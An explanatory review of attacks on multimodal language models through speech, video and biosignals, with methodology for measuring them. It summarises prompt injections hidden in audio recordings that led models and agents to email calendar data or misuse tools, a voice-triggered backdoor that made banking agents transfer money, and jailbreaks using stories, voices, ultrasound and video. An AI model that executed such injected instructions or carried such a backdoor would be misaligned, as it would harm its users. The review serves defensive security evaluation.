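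Recording the same requests more times is a poor substitute for testing more requests. Twenty versions of each of 100 requests produce 2,000 answers but still sample only 100 requests. Counting repeats as new samples is an especially easy mistake with biosignals. A dataset of 10,000 heartbeats from 12 patients provides a great deal of information about those patients but little about anyone else, so the number of people matters more than the number of heartbeats.

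### When the judge is wrong

Testing with more requests does not correct for an evaluator that mislabels answers. The evaluator, or judge, is usually another language model that classifies the attack as a success or failure based on the request and the answer. Older studies often just searched the answer for refusal phrases.

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight text attacks on three small open models and scored the results with three evaluators. One attack translated requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu. Its measured success rate was 96.0% with a search for refusal phrases, 62.7% with a trained classifier and 2.7% with a language model that scored how specific and convincing each answer was. The first figure was badly inflated. The team read 50 answers from one model and found that 31 only translated the request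 back into English. The same error can occur in speech tests, because a model that mishears a request may answer a different question without refusing.

Chouldechova and colleagues give the effect of judge error as an equation. If a is the true success rate, the judge will on average report

measured rate = t · a + f · (1 − a)

where t is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and f is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. In their example two systems are equally unsafe, with a = 0.5, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. It still gives them scores of 0.46 and 0.60. Those scores follow if t and f are 0.76 and 0.16 for the first system and 0.90 and 0.30 for the second. Overall accuracy is therefore not enough, and researchers need t and f separately for every system and every attack.

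Once t and f are known, a researcher can solve the equation for a, the true success rate. A measured rate of 7% with t = 0.90 and f = 0.03 implies a true rate of 4.6%. False positives matter most when real successes are rare, and they accumulate over repeated tries. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if an attack is tried 50 times on each request, a judge with a 1% false-positive rate would record at least one success on about 39.5% of requests even if every try had failed, assuming that the errors are independent.

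Feng, Li Liang and colleagues compared their judge with human annotators and found kappas of 0.858 for attack success and 0.813 for benign refusal. This is strong agreement, but a single kappa across all attacks could hide poor agreement on one of them. Chen and colleagues average the verdicts of three language models, which reduces the effect of any one model's quirks but doesn't correct mistakes that all three make. A judge that reads only the text of a spoken reply cannot tell whether the voice sounded threatening.

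### How noticeable a change is

A prompt injection has to escape the user's notice, so its attack success rate means little without a measure of how noticeable the change to the input is.

The signal-to-noise ratio compares the power of the recording with the power of the change:

signal-to-noise ratio = 10 · log₁₀( P(signal) / P(change) ) decibels

At a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 decibels, the change has a hundredth of the recording's power, and at 30 decibels a thousandth. The ratio doesn't account for how hearing works. A listener may notice a faint whistle in a pause but miss a much stronger sound during a loud vowel. Speech researchers therefore add two scores, both computed by comparing the altered recording with a reference. PESQ estimates how listeners would rate the quality, from about 1 (bad) to 4.5 (excellent). STOI estimates how intelligible the words remain, usually on a scale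 from 0 to 1.

Chen and colleagues measured all three on speech recordings for different ways of limiting the change:

| Limit on the change | Signal-to-noise ratio | PESQ | STOI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cap on every single reading | 9.87 dB | 1.18 | 0.77 |
| A penalty on the total size | 22.15 dB | 2.23 | 0.90 |
| A change shaped like room echo | 29.27 dB | 3.16 | 0.92 |

The last two rows are almost equal in intelligibility but far apart in quality, so a high STOI is not evidence that an attack would go unnoticed. The scores also depend on the reference recording. For the echo method, Chen and colleagues compared the altered recording with a version of the original that already had a natural echo. This is reasonable if the listener expects room echo, but the scores leave out the echo itself, which someone who knew the dry original might notice. Listening tests would be a better way than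 any of these scores to find out whether people notice an attack.

Video needs a measure of consistency between frames. Let d(t) be the change that an attacker makes to frame t. The added flicker is the average of ‖d(t+1) − d(t)‖ over the clip. A faint pattern that stays the same in every frame adds no flicker and may look like dirt on the lens, while an equally faint pattern that changes with each frame shimmers. Measures of single frames can miss an attack entirely. *Understanding and Benchmarking the Trustworthiness in Multimodal LLMs for Video Understanding* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests models on clips with missing or reordered frames. Each remaining frame is unchanged, but a viewer may see the picture jump.

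For biosignals, it is better to test whether a body could have produced the signal than whether a person can feel the change. A cardiologist or software may notice that a forged voltage is impossible. In a standard ECG, the voltage in lead II equals the sum of leads I and III at every instant, and an attacker who alters each lead separately breaks that rule. Neighbouring EEG electrodes pick up overlapping activity, so a change in only one of them looks like a loose contact. Each pulse in a PPG should follow a heartbeat in the ECG by a fraction of a second. However, a replayed recording of the victim's own heart can pass all of these checks.

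No single numerical budget works across these signals. Image researchers often let each pixel change by up to 8 of its 255 steps of brightness, about 3% of the range, which is hard to see. A random change of 3% of the range at every reading of a sound file would be audible as hiss in any pause. Budgets don't even transfer between biosignals, since ten microvolts is about 1% of a typical ECG peak but can be as large as a faint brain wave. Converting to decibels removes the units, but ears, eyes and diagnostic software still differ in what they detect. To compare modalities, researchers could instead adjust the budget in each one until, say, people pick out the altered signal from a pair only 55% of the time, and compare attack success at that level.

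### The same request in every modality

If a model refuses 95% of written requests from one dataset and 70% of spoken requests from another, the gap may exist because the spoken requests were milder. A matched-content design rules out this explanation by giving the model the same requests in each modality.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a test set called AdvBench-Omni in *Omni-Safety under Cross-Modality Conflict*. They took 520 harmful written requests and made 11 versions of each, using text, image, audio, video and combinations of these. For images and video they printed the words in black on a white background, and for audio they used a speech synthesiser. They avoided image generators because a generated picture adds details to the request and may leave others out. They put 500 harmless requests through the same process, for a total of 11,220 items.

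The team checked the match by comparing a model's internal states for each version with those for the original text. On a scale where 1 means the same direction, similarity stayed above 0.85 in most layers for printed or spoken versions but fell to between 0.6 and 0.7 in the later layers for generated pictures. This check relies on the model under test, so a low score could mean that the model failed to read the input. A simpler check is to have the model repeat the request. Feng, Li Liang and colleagues ran a similar check with a separate speech recogniser and replaced English recordings in which it got more than a quarter of the words wrong. Without such a check, a model that cannot understand the speech may look safe.

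Results are harder to interpret when a request combines text and an image. Wang, Li and colleagues split each request so that the model had to use both inputs. For example, the text might ask about "the thing in the image" while the image contains the missing word. The model refused these requests less often, but this could be because it had to assemble the request or because it had to read part of it from an image. A text-only version with the missing word on a separate line would help to separate these two causes.

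But the matched design also removes much of what makes each modality different. A video of printed words shows no events. Synthetic speech usually lacks the hesitations, restarts and overlapping voices of real conversation, and the standard voice in the audio study was a middle-aged man with a neutral accent and tone. Feng, Li Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their recordings may not represent spontaneous speech, natural accents or background noise. A matched test is therefore good evidence of whether refusals learned from text work on another channel, but it only weakly indicates how often real speakers would get past them. The design can't be used for most biosignals, because a heartbeat cannot express a written request.

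### Files, air and skin

Most laboratory attacks feed a file directly to the model. A sound from a loudspeaker reaches it in a different form, roughly

y = h ∗ (x + d) + n

where x is the original sound, d is the attacker's change, h is the combined effect of the loudspeaker, room and microphone, ∗ means that each sound is smeared into a series of echoes, and n is background noise. A change may therefore work in one room and fail in the next. The audio study by Feng, Li Liang and colleagues included no playback through air, so its rates do not directly apply to an attacker across the room. On the body, the signal depends on how well the electrode touches the skin, which changes as the wearer sweats or moves.

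For some attacks, supplying the altered input as a file is still the realistic test. An altered meeting recording is uploaded to the assistant without being played through a speaker, and someone who tampers with an EEG headset's software does not need to touch the wearer's skin. The test should follow the route the attacker would use. Where both digital and physical routes are possible, reporting the attack's success rate for each shows how much of its success carries over to the physical route.

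### From small open models to the strongest commercial ones

Researchers mostly test small open models because they can run them cheaply and inspect their internals. The ten models in the audio study have between 3 and 30 billion parameters, and none is a closed commercial product. Commercial systems may add filters and account monitoring, which a test of the model alone doesn't cover. Companies such as OpenAI run their own tests of voice products.

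Chen and colleagues tested whether attacks developed on open models transfer to three commercial voice agents. Depending on the attacker's goal, success ranged from 52% to 98% on two agents closely related to the open models, and from 14% to 65% on a third, which had the same audio encoder as one of the open models but a larger language model. These rates overstate the risk somewhat, since the team sent only recordings that had already worked on the open models. The agents were also commercial versions of open models, so the results are weak evidence about products unrelated to any open model.

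A model's size and price do not reliably predict its robustness. Wang, Chen and colleagues compared five commercial and 18 open video models, all now old, and found the commercial ones generally more trustworthy. But on adversarial perturbations, two open models with about 7 billion parameters came first and second, while the commercial models ranked 6th, 12th, 13th, 17th and 18th. A finding on small open models is best treated as a reason to test the strongest commercial models, not as an estimate of how they would perform.

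### What a study should report

Nguyen and colleagues list the records that another researcher would need to check and repeat a study of text jailbreaks. With additions for speech, video and biosignals, a minimum list would be:

- Describe the attacker: who they are, what they know about the model and the defence, and which part of the input they control.
- Define success, and say whether the rate counts single answers or requests with at least one successful answer.
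- Give the source and number of the requests or recordings and how the team chose them. For biosignals, give the number of people.
- Name the exact model version and its settings, including the audio sampling rate, video frames per second or electrode channels.
- State the number of tries, the stopping rule and the computing cost, and show the success rate at several numbers of tries.
- Test the unaltered input with the same settings and the same number of tries.
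- For a defence, give the attack success rate, benign refusal rate and delay with and without it, and say whether the attacker adapted to it.
- Identify the judge and its instructions, and report its false positives and false negatives against human labels for each attack and modality.
- If the attack depends on stealth, name the measure and the reference signal, and include a test with listeners, viewers or clinicians.
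- Say whether the signal arrived as a file, through air or through the body, and describe the distance, loudness, equipment and number of rooms or wearers.
- Give a 95% interval, the outcome for each request, and the variation between complete repeats of the experiment.

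## Laboratory attacks on speech input

Attacks on voice systems are older than audio-language models. In 2017 Zhang and colleagues controlled voice assistants with commands pitched too high for people to hear. A microphone's response is not exactly proportional to sound pressure, and the resulting distortion can turn a high-pitched signal back into ordinary speech inside the device. Early versions of the attack needed special ultrasonic equipment. NUIT, an attack from 2023, used ordinary loudspeakers, and according to the University of Texas at San Antonio, whose researchers helped develop it, watching a malicious YouTube video was enough to make a smart device vulnerable. Other attacks used audible sounds that people could not understand. In *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems* (2019), Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues studied commands that listeners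 took for noise but recognisers transcribed correctly. They noted that such attacks often depended on detailed knowledge of the target model. In 2018 Carlini and Wagner altered recordings so slightly that they sounded almost unchanged, yet a recogniser transcribed them as a sentence the attackers had chosen. The systems in these experiments are now out of date, so the reported success rates do not describe current systems.

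### When language models began to take sound directly

Those early attacks aimed to produce a wrong transcript or trigger a short command, such as opening a website. The assistants had no trained refusals to overcome. Attackers can attempt more with audio-language models, which began appearing in large numbers in 2023, because these models answer open-ended questions and some can search the web or send email.

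Models that process audio directly receive the tone, accent and background noise that a transcript leaves out, and any of these may affect whether they refuse a request. Luo and colleagues cite experiments by Sadasivan and colleagues in which even natural background noise could steer a model's behaviour.

AI assistants are in one respect harder to attack than speech recognisers were. An attacker usually controlled a recogniser's whole input and only had to change one answer to another. Chen and colleagues point out that an attacker who tampers with a recording for an AI assistant controls only part of the model's input and has to shape a long response to a request they have never seen. Chen and colleagues know of only one earlier study of this problem, in which Bagdasaryan and colleagues (2023) attacked two early models with changes that people could plainly hear.

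### One hundred requests, ten open models

In May 2026 Feng, Li Liang and colleagues compared several jailbreaks on ten open audio-language models. They took 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a test set written for text models, converted them to synthetic speech, and gave the models only the audio. The attacker needs no access to the models' internals.

Feng and colleagues sort attacks into four layers, according to what the attacker changes:

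- **Meaning.** The attacker changes the words, for example by putting the request into a story. This is a text jailbreak read aloud.
- **Voice.** The attacker changes how someone says the words, including the accent, emotion, apparent age and speed. Feng and colleagues also count a change of language here.
- **Waveform.** The attacker processes the recording afterwards. This can mean ordinary editing, such as adding echo, or a computed adversarial perturbation.
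- **Internal representation.** The attacker starts from the audio tokens or encoder outputs that would lead to the desired answer and works back to a sound. This usually requires access to at least part of the model.

The experiments covered the first three layers, and for waveforms they covered only ordinary editing.

| Attack | Layer | Tries per request | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
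| Plain reading | None | 1 | 0.071 |
| Pressing the model openly to comply | Meaning | 1 | 0.176 |
| Request set in a story or role-play | Meaning | 1 | 0.376 |
| Request placed among harmless tasks | Meaning | 1 | 0.165 |
| Different voices and languages | Voice | 20 | 0.458 |
| Edited recordings | Waveform | 20 | 0.223 |

Using a story raised the success rate to about five times that of a plain reading with a single try. This technique depends little on sound, since text jailbreaks have long used role-play. Feng and colleagues did not test the same stories in writing, so it is unclear from their results whether speech makes a story more or less effective. The results do show that these models' refusals are weak against an attack developers have known about for years.

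The voice result of 0.458 is the highest in the table, but it is the best of 20 tries and mixes the effect of translation with that of the voice itself. A translation service put the requests into nine languages besides English, and only 283 of the 2,000 recordings were in English. Translation is another familiar way to get around refusals in text, so a written test in the same ten languages might have revealed part of the same weakness.

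Feng and colleagues found that, with 20 tries, the successful recordings were spread across many languages, accents and emotions, but they warn that this pattern cannot show which feature caused the success. Other experiments they cite come closer to separating the effects. Roh and colleagues found that synthetic foreign accents got past refusals more often than native ones, and an earlier study by some of the same team found that moderately expressed emotion worked better than other intensities. People naturally differ in accent and emotional expression, so these weaknesses could also make a model less safe for some groups of speakers than for others.

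The waveform result is lower but clearer evidence of a weakness specific to sound. All of these recordings were in English, with the same synthetic voice and the same words. In a sample of 160 edited recordings, a separate recogniser got 1.9% of the words wrong on average, so the editing had left the speech intelligible. The attack success rate still rose from 0.071 to 0.223, and replaying the unedited recording 20 times could not have produced that rise. A text-only test would miss this increase because the transcript stays the same.

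### Different models, different weaknesses

The models behind these averages differ widely. The table shows four of the ten, with the share of harmless requests each refused when Feng and colleagues added no defence.

| Model | Plain reading | Story | Voices and languages | Edited recordings | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.06 |
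| Qwen3-Omni | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Voxtral-Small | 0.19 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| MOSS-Audio-4B | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.56 |

Audio Flamingo 3 complied with more plain requests than requests framed as stories, but ordinary audio editing got a harmful answer to 62 of the 100 requests. With Qwen3-Omni, the largest model in the test, editing worked on only one of the 100 requests, while stories worked on 45. A developer who tested only one layer could easily conclude that a vulnerable model was safe. The low figures for MOSS-Audio-4B are weaker evidence of safety than they appear, because it also refused more than half of the harmless requests.

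Editing raised the success rate by at least 11 percentage points on six of the ten models and by five points or less on the other four. The weakness is therefore common but not inherent in audio-language models. Feng and colleagues did not investigate what the four resistant models have in common. These models come from different developers, and one of them, MOSS-Audio-4B, has a larger model in the same family on which editing raised the success rate from 7% to 34%.

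The attacks also differ in speed. Preparing a request, sending it and scoring the answer took on average 3.3 seconds for a plain reading, 11.9 for a story and 74.8 for 20 different voices. Feng and colleagues conclude that the story is the more practical threat, which is true for someone who wants harmful answers in bulk. But a user who wants one particular answer can easily wait 75 seconds. A guard model that checked each recording first barely lowered the voice attack's success, to 0.441. A provider that limits or watches repeated requests would make the attack harder, but the tests included no such limits.

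### An attacker who controls only a recording

Chen and colleagues presented a prompt injection attack at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2026. The attacker controls only a recording, which might be a music clip, an online video, or a file that an automated agent collects from a web page. In an online meeting, a participant could send the altered sound through their own microphone channel.

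Chen and colleagues call their attack AudioHijack. They used a model's weights to compute slight changes to a recording, usually 15 seconds long, and tested the altered recording with requests they had not used to prepare it. They tried to make the model misbehave in six ways: claim that it could not hear anything, refuse a harmless request, state a falsehood, pass on a malicious link, adopt an odd persona or misuse a tool.

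Chen and colleagues report average success rates of 84% to 94% for five kinds of misbehaviour, each tested on 13 models. They tested a sixth kind, tool misuse, on only three of those models, with averages from 79% to 96%. They report the wider range as the result across all 13 models, but the narrower one better summarises how widely the attack works, although the difference is small.

Attacks succeeded only 15% to 42% of the time on SpeechGPT, an early design from 2023 that resisted much better than the other models. Chen and colleagues attribute this to its small vocabulary of 1,000 audio tokens, which leaves an attacker few ways to adjust the input. Two other models that use tokens have more than 16,300 each and gave little protection. A developer could return to a small vocabulary, but describing sound more coarsely would probably make the model worse at understanding speech.

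Two other models, VITA-Audio and Llama-Omni, sometimes repeated the attacker's false claim and then corrected it later in the same response. The attack controls the start of a response more than the rest, which may explain why multi-step misbehaviour is harder to produce.

Longer recordings weakened the attack as well. Chen and colleagues altered 15 seconds of longer clips to try to make the smallest model reply that it could not hear. The success rate fell from 97% for a one-minute clip to 58% for a ten-minute clip. Altering 30 seconds of the ten-minute clip raised it to 89%. A recording of an hour-long meeting might therefore be harder to attack than a short voice note, but the experiments stopped at ten minutes because the hardware ran out of memory. Preparing the one-minute clip took 32 minutes on two professional graphics cards, which a small criminal group could afford.

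### The model that asked first

The clearest obstacle to tool misuse was a model asking the user for confirmation. In the hardest test, the attackers tried to make a model look up the user's calendar and email the entries to a stranger. This worked 95% of the time on Ultravox and 83% on Phi-4-Multimodal, but only 59% on Voxtral-Mini, which often stalled the attack by asking the user to confirm before it sent the email. Voxtral-Mini's result alone pulled the average for this test down to 79%, the low end of the published range.

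A confirmation question exposes this attack even if nobody noticed anything wrong with the recording, because the user never asked for an email. Chen and colleagues call the resistance modest. The same model still carried out between 89% and 96% of the single-step attacks, in which it searched the web or downloaded a file. In those tests the model did not usually ask before acting, and a malicious download can do its damage in a single step.

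### Commercial agents and their makers' replies

Chen and colleagues tested whether their attack transferred to three commercial agents: Phi-4-Multimodal on Microsoft's Azure service, and Mistral's Voxtral-Mini and Voxtral-Small. Using only recordings that had already worked on open models, they caused tool misuse in 58%, 65% and 41% of trials, respectively. The agents used a different internal format for tool instructions from the one the attackers had prepared for, so the attack did not depend on knowing the agents' format. Precision fell more than the rate of tool misuse, with only 14% of attempts on Voxtral-Small producing the attacker's exact web link.

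The attack needs the weights of the target model or a closely related one. Chen and colleagues found that it still did not transfer adequately between model families. Keeping weights secret may not be enough to prevent it, because future attackers may learn to work from a model's answers alone.

Chen and colleagues reported the problem to both companies before publication. Futurism reported that Mistral did not respond to a request for comment from the magazine IEEE Spectrum. Microsoft replied that the research used "controlled, direct interactions with the model itself", whereas developers often build models into applications. It said it offers developers tools to add further layers of protection.

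Microsoft's description of the study is accurate. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only stand-alone models and a few simple agents, not complete products or devices. An application that asks before sending email, or that allows downloads only from approved sites, could block many of the actions in their tests. But Microsoft offers these tools to developers and did not say how many use them. Its reply gives researchers a reason to test complete products but does not show that those products are safe.

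Futurism described the altered sound as completely undetectable to the human ear, but the research did not show this. Chen and colleagues used computed scores to assess sound quality and did not include human participants in their experiments.

### A backdoor that a voice sets off

*You Are the Trigger* gives a short history of audio backdoors. In 2022 Koffas and colleagues used an ultrasonic signal as the trigger, and Shi and colleagues used short sounds that resembled birdsong or footsteps. Later triggers included the acoustics of a particular room. After corrupting the model, the attacker still had to get the trigger into the audio at the right moment.

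In October 2026, *You Are the Trigger*, from a team at Imperial College London, removed that second step by using a person's natural voice as the trigger. The attacker needs some public recordings of the victim and access to a model while someone is adapting it for use, which a dishonest employee or a compromised supplier might have. Two minutes of real speech and 18 minutes of speech from a voice-cloning program were enough. After that, the attacker only has to wait for the victim to speak. A chief executive or a journalist would be an obvious target because recordings of them are easy to find.

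In the first test, the backdoor was meant to replace the victim's words with a fixed phrase. It worked best on the actor Judi Dench, succeeding on 90.2% of her unseen recordings in the speech recogniser Whisper-medium and 97.0% in another recogniser, Parakeet. Other people's speech triggered it in 1.7% of cases on Whisper-medium and 0% on Parakeet. For four other actors, the success rate on Whisper-medium was between 49.9% and 67.7%, and the average across all five was about 64%.

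Even a rate of 50% could be very harmful if one activation is enough. The team trained the recognisers to add an instruction to transfer $5,000 to whatever the victim said, and passed the transcripts to language-model agents in a simulated bank. Whisper-medium inserted the instruction in 93.2% of the victim's recordings. When it did, the agents made the transfer between 47.9% of the time, for Claude Haiku, and 82.3%, for Claude Opus. Multiplying the averages suggests that between 45% and 77% of the victim's utterances would have led to a transfer. With transcripts from a small Qwen audio-language model, GPT-4o executed 94.8% of the inserted instructions. (The abstract gives different figures, 96.9% for insertion and at most 87.5% for execution. The averages here come from the detailed results.)

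These results show little about how well the agents resist attacks. Each agent received the corrupted transcript as its user's own message, so it had no direct sign that anyone else had written the instruction. GPT-4o, released in 2024, is also an old model. A more capable agent might notice that it is odd for a request about the weather to end with a bank transfer, or it might carry out the instruction more reliably.

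The trigger is invisible in transcripts, but the inserted instruction is visible, so a text filter or a confirmation question could catch it. Subtler changes are harder to catch. In another test, the model added or removed a "not" in the victim's sentences, which leaves nothing for a filter to flag. It made the correct change in 35.0% of the recordings where one was possible.

### How someone might notice or remove it

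The corrupted models had side effects. Whisper-medium's error rate on FLEURS, a standard set of recordings, rose from 6.7% to 13.2% of words. Two Qwen audio-language models produced the attacker's phrase on 26% and 19% of ordinary FLEURS recordings, much more often than the recognisers did. Voices similar to a victim's also set off the backdoor in some cases. In Whisper-medium, this happened with 10.9% of recordings of the voices closest to that of Naomi Watts, another victim. A buyer who compared the model with the original on a few hundred recordings would probably spot the worst of these problems.

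Added noise and a moderate echo lowered the trigger's success rate for Dench from 90.2% to between 81% and 84%. Limiting the audio to telephone frequencies cut the average to 53.2%, though results varied very widely between repeats of the training. This drop may mean that the model relies partly on high frequencies to recognise her, but three repeats are too few to be sure.

Further training on clean speech nearly always removed the backdoor from Whisper-medium, leaving an attack success rate of at most 2.3%. A customer who adapts the recogniser to medical vocabulary might therefore remove the backdoor without knowing it was there. The backdoor was harder to remove from the small Qwen model. For Watts, further training on speeches from the European Parliament lowered the success rate only from 50.9% to 45.7%. Removing the backdoor completely required correctly transcribed recordings of Watts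 herself, which a customer cannot easily obtain without knowing who the victim is.

The team also tried disguising voices before the model received them. This defeated most attacks that were not designed for it, but an attacker who included disguised speech in the training brought the success rate back up to between 53% and 99%. One disguising method transcribes the speech and reads it out in an entirely different voice. For this test, the published comparison has no figure for other people's disguised speech, so the corrupted model may have been reacting partly to the disguise itself.

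### Rooms, live conversation and closed models

Chen and colleagues and Feng and colleagues both sent audio files directly to the models, as happens when a user uploads a recording. Playing AudioHijack's audio through a loudspeaker would be a different test. The attack's changes to the audio imitate a room's echo, and a real room would add its own, which might or might not spoil the attack. *You Are the Trigger* simulated noise and echo by editing files.

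In *Sirens' Whisper*, Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) played their attack through the air. They returned to sounds near the upper limit of hearing and used consumer loudspeakers to deliver whole spoken prompts, whereas earlier researchers had delivered short commands. The attacker needs a loudspeaker near the victim's device, or a video that the victim plays, but no access to the target model. On commercial models, up to 94% of the prompts avoided a refusal, and the score for specific and convincing answers reached 0.925. Listeners in a controlled test could not distinguish background sound containing the attack from the background sound alone.

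Those figures are best cases, so they are not comparable with the other studies' averages. Ling and colleagues explain that sounds this high fade quickly in air and that small changes in position or angle affect them strongly. The practical danger is also hard to judge because the attack was a jailbreak, and a stranger gains little from making someone else's assistant give a harmful answer aloud. Ling and colleagues expect the same method to carry prompt injections, which would be much more useful to a stranger. A microphone's built-in filter offers little protection because the distortion turns the signal into ordinary speech before the filter acts.

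Feng and colleagues left out full-duplex systems, which listen while they speak, and Chen and colleagues supplied each recording whole. Chen and colleagues use the term "full-duplex" for models that produce speech as well as text. A system that never stops listening gives an attacker more opportunities to act, but it may also interrupt the attack or split the altered sound at a point the attacker could not predict. Feng and colleagues cite work by Ivry and Watanabe in which instructions inserted partway through a harmless conversation got past the initial safety filters. This suggests that testing single recordings could miss some attacks on live systems.

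The strongest closed models are missing from these experiments for two separate reasons. Attacks that use stories, voices and edited recordings require only the ability to send audio, so researchers could try them on closed models, but Feng and colleagues chose open ones. AudioHijack has no clear way to attack a model unless a related model has been published. Researchers could therefore check the rates for the story, voice and editing attacks on current commercial products within days, though some of their accounts would be suspended. A fair test of AudioHijack would need the help of the companies that hold the weights.

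## Laboratory attacks on video input

Most videos have a soundtrack, so many of the attacks on speech can also reach a model through video. The picture gives attackers further options. They can spread a harmful request over several seconds so that no single frame contains all of it. The system samples and compresses the frames, so the model does not see the same video as a human viewer. A camera may run for hours, in which case a filter has no finished file to check before the model starts to answer.

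### How much of a video the model sees

A ten-minute clip at 30 frames a second has 18,000 frames. A model that reads 64 of them at even intervals sees one every 9.4 seconds. If a passage of L seconds falls at random in a video of T seconds, and the model reads N evenly spaced frames, the chance that the model sees any of the passage is

P = L · N / T

as long as the passage is shorter than the gap between frames. For a two-second passage, P = 2 × 64 / 600 = 0.21, or about one time in five. An attacker who knows which frames the model reads can place the passage in a gap. Reading 300 frames would make every gap two seconds long, at nearly five times the cost.

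If a filter also samples 64 evenly spaced frames but starts at a different, random moment, it has only the same 21% chance of sampling a two-second passage that the model has sampled. It therefore misses about four in five of the passages that reach the model. A filter meant to protect the model has to inspect the same frames as the model, while one meant to protect human viewers has to inspect many more because people watch the whole video.

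### Harmful footage that models overlook

Platforms can use video models to check uploads, and viewers can use them to summarise a video before watching it. Someone who uploads violent footage may want the model to miss it. That aim, and the resulting harm to viewers, distinguish this attack from jailbreaks and prompt injections.

In *Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models*, Cao, Song and colleagues (2025) hid violence, crime and pornography in 200 ordinary videos without any access to the models. They then asked five open models, now old, whether each video contained such material. When a harmful clip replaced four seconds of the video, the models wrongly answered no in 93% to 100% of cases. They missed a small harmful picture in the corner of every frame in 71% to 99% of cases, and a half-transparent one over the whole frame in 76% to 100%.

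Sparse sampling appears to be only part of the reason that the models missed the four-second clips, though Cao and colleagues consider it the main one. If a model samples 16 frames from a two-minute video, a four-second clip contains a sampled frame about half the time, so a model that recognised every harmful frame would miss only about half of the clips. The other two attacks put harmful material in every frame and still mostly worked. Cao and colleagues also found that one model's image encoder, tested alone, recognised more of the harmful videos than the complete model did. Some of the evidence therefore reached the model and was lost later.

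Even when a model correctly answered "yes," its answer could be poorly grounded in the video. For one video less than two minutes long, a model reported a theft but placed it at minute 59.

Zhu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do Input-Level Defenses Transfer to Observation-Level Attacks on VideoLLMs?*, tested whether existing defences that clean up the sampled frames would help against these attacks. They tried 825 combinations of eleven defences, five models, five attacks and three kinds of harmful content. In the great majority, the model detected the harmful content in less than 10% of videos. The choice of defence mattered less than the model, the attack or the type of content. This is unsurprising because most of the defences remove small perturbations, which these attacks do not depend on. Cleaning also cannot restore a frame the system never sampled. When the harmful material was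 in every frame, Zhu and colleagues traced the loss to the compression step by switching it off.

One of the defences, made for video, relies on smooth motion from frame to frame. It did no better, because frames sampled seconds apart don't show smooth motion. Developers who want a model to notice brief or small events will probably have to change how it samples and compresses video.

### Harmful requests that refer to a video

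In a jailbreak, the user wants the model to process the video. *Video-SafetyBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) pairs each of 1,132 generated ten-second videos with two written requests, giving 2,264 pairs. One request is openly harmful. The other replaces the harmful words with a reference such as "the device shown in the video", so the text looks harmless on its own.

The attack success rate over 24 models averaged 39.1% for the openly harmful requests and 67.2% for the harmless-looking ones. The ranges were wide:

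| Request | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful | 7.8% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 77.7% (LLaVA-Video-7B) |
| Harmless-looking | 19.9% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 86.5% (MiniCPM-o-2.6) |

These models are out of date, but the gap between the two kinds of request is a good reason to test newer models the same way. A filter that checks only the user's text would pass most of the harmless-looking requests.

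Liu and colleagues used a language model to score each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. They counted an attack as successful if the score, weighted by the judge's confidence, was above 2.85. They chose this threshold to match human labels and reached 91% agreement, but the judge still marked 12.3% of harmless answers as harmful. That is higher than the 7.8% success rate they reported for attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the judge must wrongly mark harmless answers less often for some models than for others.

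Most of the weakness appears even when the model reads a single frame. With the harmless-looking requests, the attack success rate on Qwen2.5-VL-72B was 66.9% with one frame and 77.2% with 64. The rate rose more on LLaVA-Video-72B with openly harmful requests, from 52.0% to 72.0%. More frames help a model notice a brief event, but in these tests they also made the models easier to jailbreak.

### Varied scenes and moving pictures

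Kang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Multimodal Large Language Models using Multi-Clip Video*, investigated why extra frames have this effect. Their dataset, MCV SafetyBench, contains 2,920 videos, two for each of 1,460 harmful requests. Each video joins four two-second clips of different scenes related to the request. One video in each pair displays the request on screen, while the other is used with the request in the user's text. Every attack also used a role-play story, so the results measure the effect of adding video to such a story.

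When the request was in the text, the average success rate across eight open models rose from 57% with one clip to 65% with four clips. Most of this increase came from four models, whose rates rose by 9 to 18 percentage points, while the other four rose by about 4 points or less. When the request was displayed on screen, the average rate was higher but increased less, from 67% to 70%.

Kang and colleagues then compared several inputs on four models, with the request on screen each time. The table gives average attack success rates.

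| Model | Frames sent as separate images | Video of the text alone | One clip repeated | Varied clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50.9% | 68.1% | 63.7% | 77.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 58.9% | 72.3% | 55.0% | 72.6% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 46.5% | 64.7% | 44.9% | 64.8% |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 33.4% | 40.8% | 28.3% | 49.9% |

The clearest result is the difference between the first and last columns. All four models complied 14 to 26 points more often when they received the frames as a video. Their developers had apparently taught them to be more careful with images than with video.

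The evidence that movement matters is weaker. Kang and colleagues conclude that moving video is more dangerous than static video, but on Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B, the difference in effectiveness between a static video of the written request and one with four scenes was less than half a point.

They also conclude that varied content, not length, makes models vulnerable, because repeating one clip worked less well than showing different ones. However, repeating a clip also worked less well than showing the same kind of clip once. On Qwen3-VL-8B, success fell from 72.4% for one showing to 55.3% for two. The second showing doesn't make the video less varied, so something else about repetition must have affected the models.

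In tests on two commercial models from 2025, with the request on screen, using five clips instead of one raised the success rate from 34.3% to 41.3% on Gemini 2.5 Flash but lowered it from 26.2% to 23.3% on GPT-5-mini. No video in the dataset is longer than ten seconds.

### A filter that checks one frame

Because the models handled images more safely than video, Kang and colleagues tried using an image check to filter videos. Before a model receives a video, the system gives it one randomly chosen frame as an image. If the model classifies the frame as unsafe, the system blocks the video.

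| Model | Attack success rate without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 80.3% | 33.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.2% | 0.6% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 65.3% | 29.7% |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 50.7% | 5.6% |
| Average | 67.3% | 17.4% |

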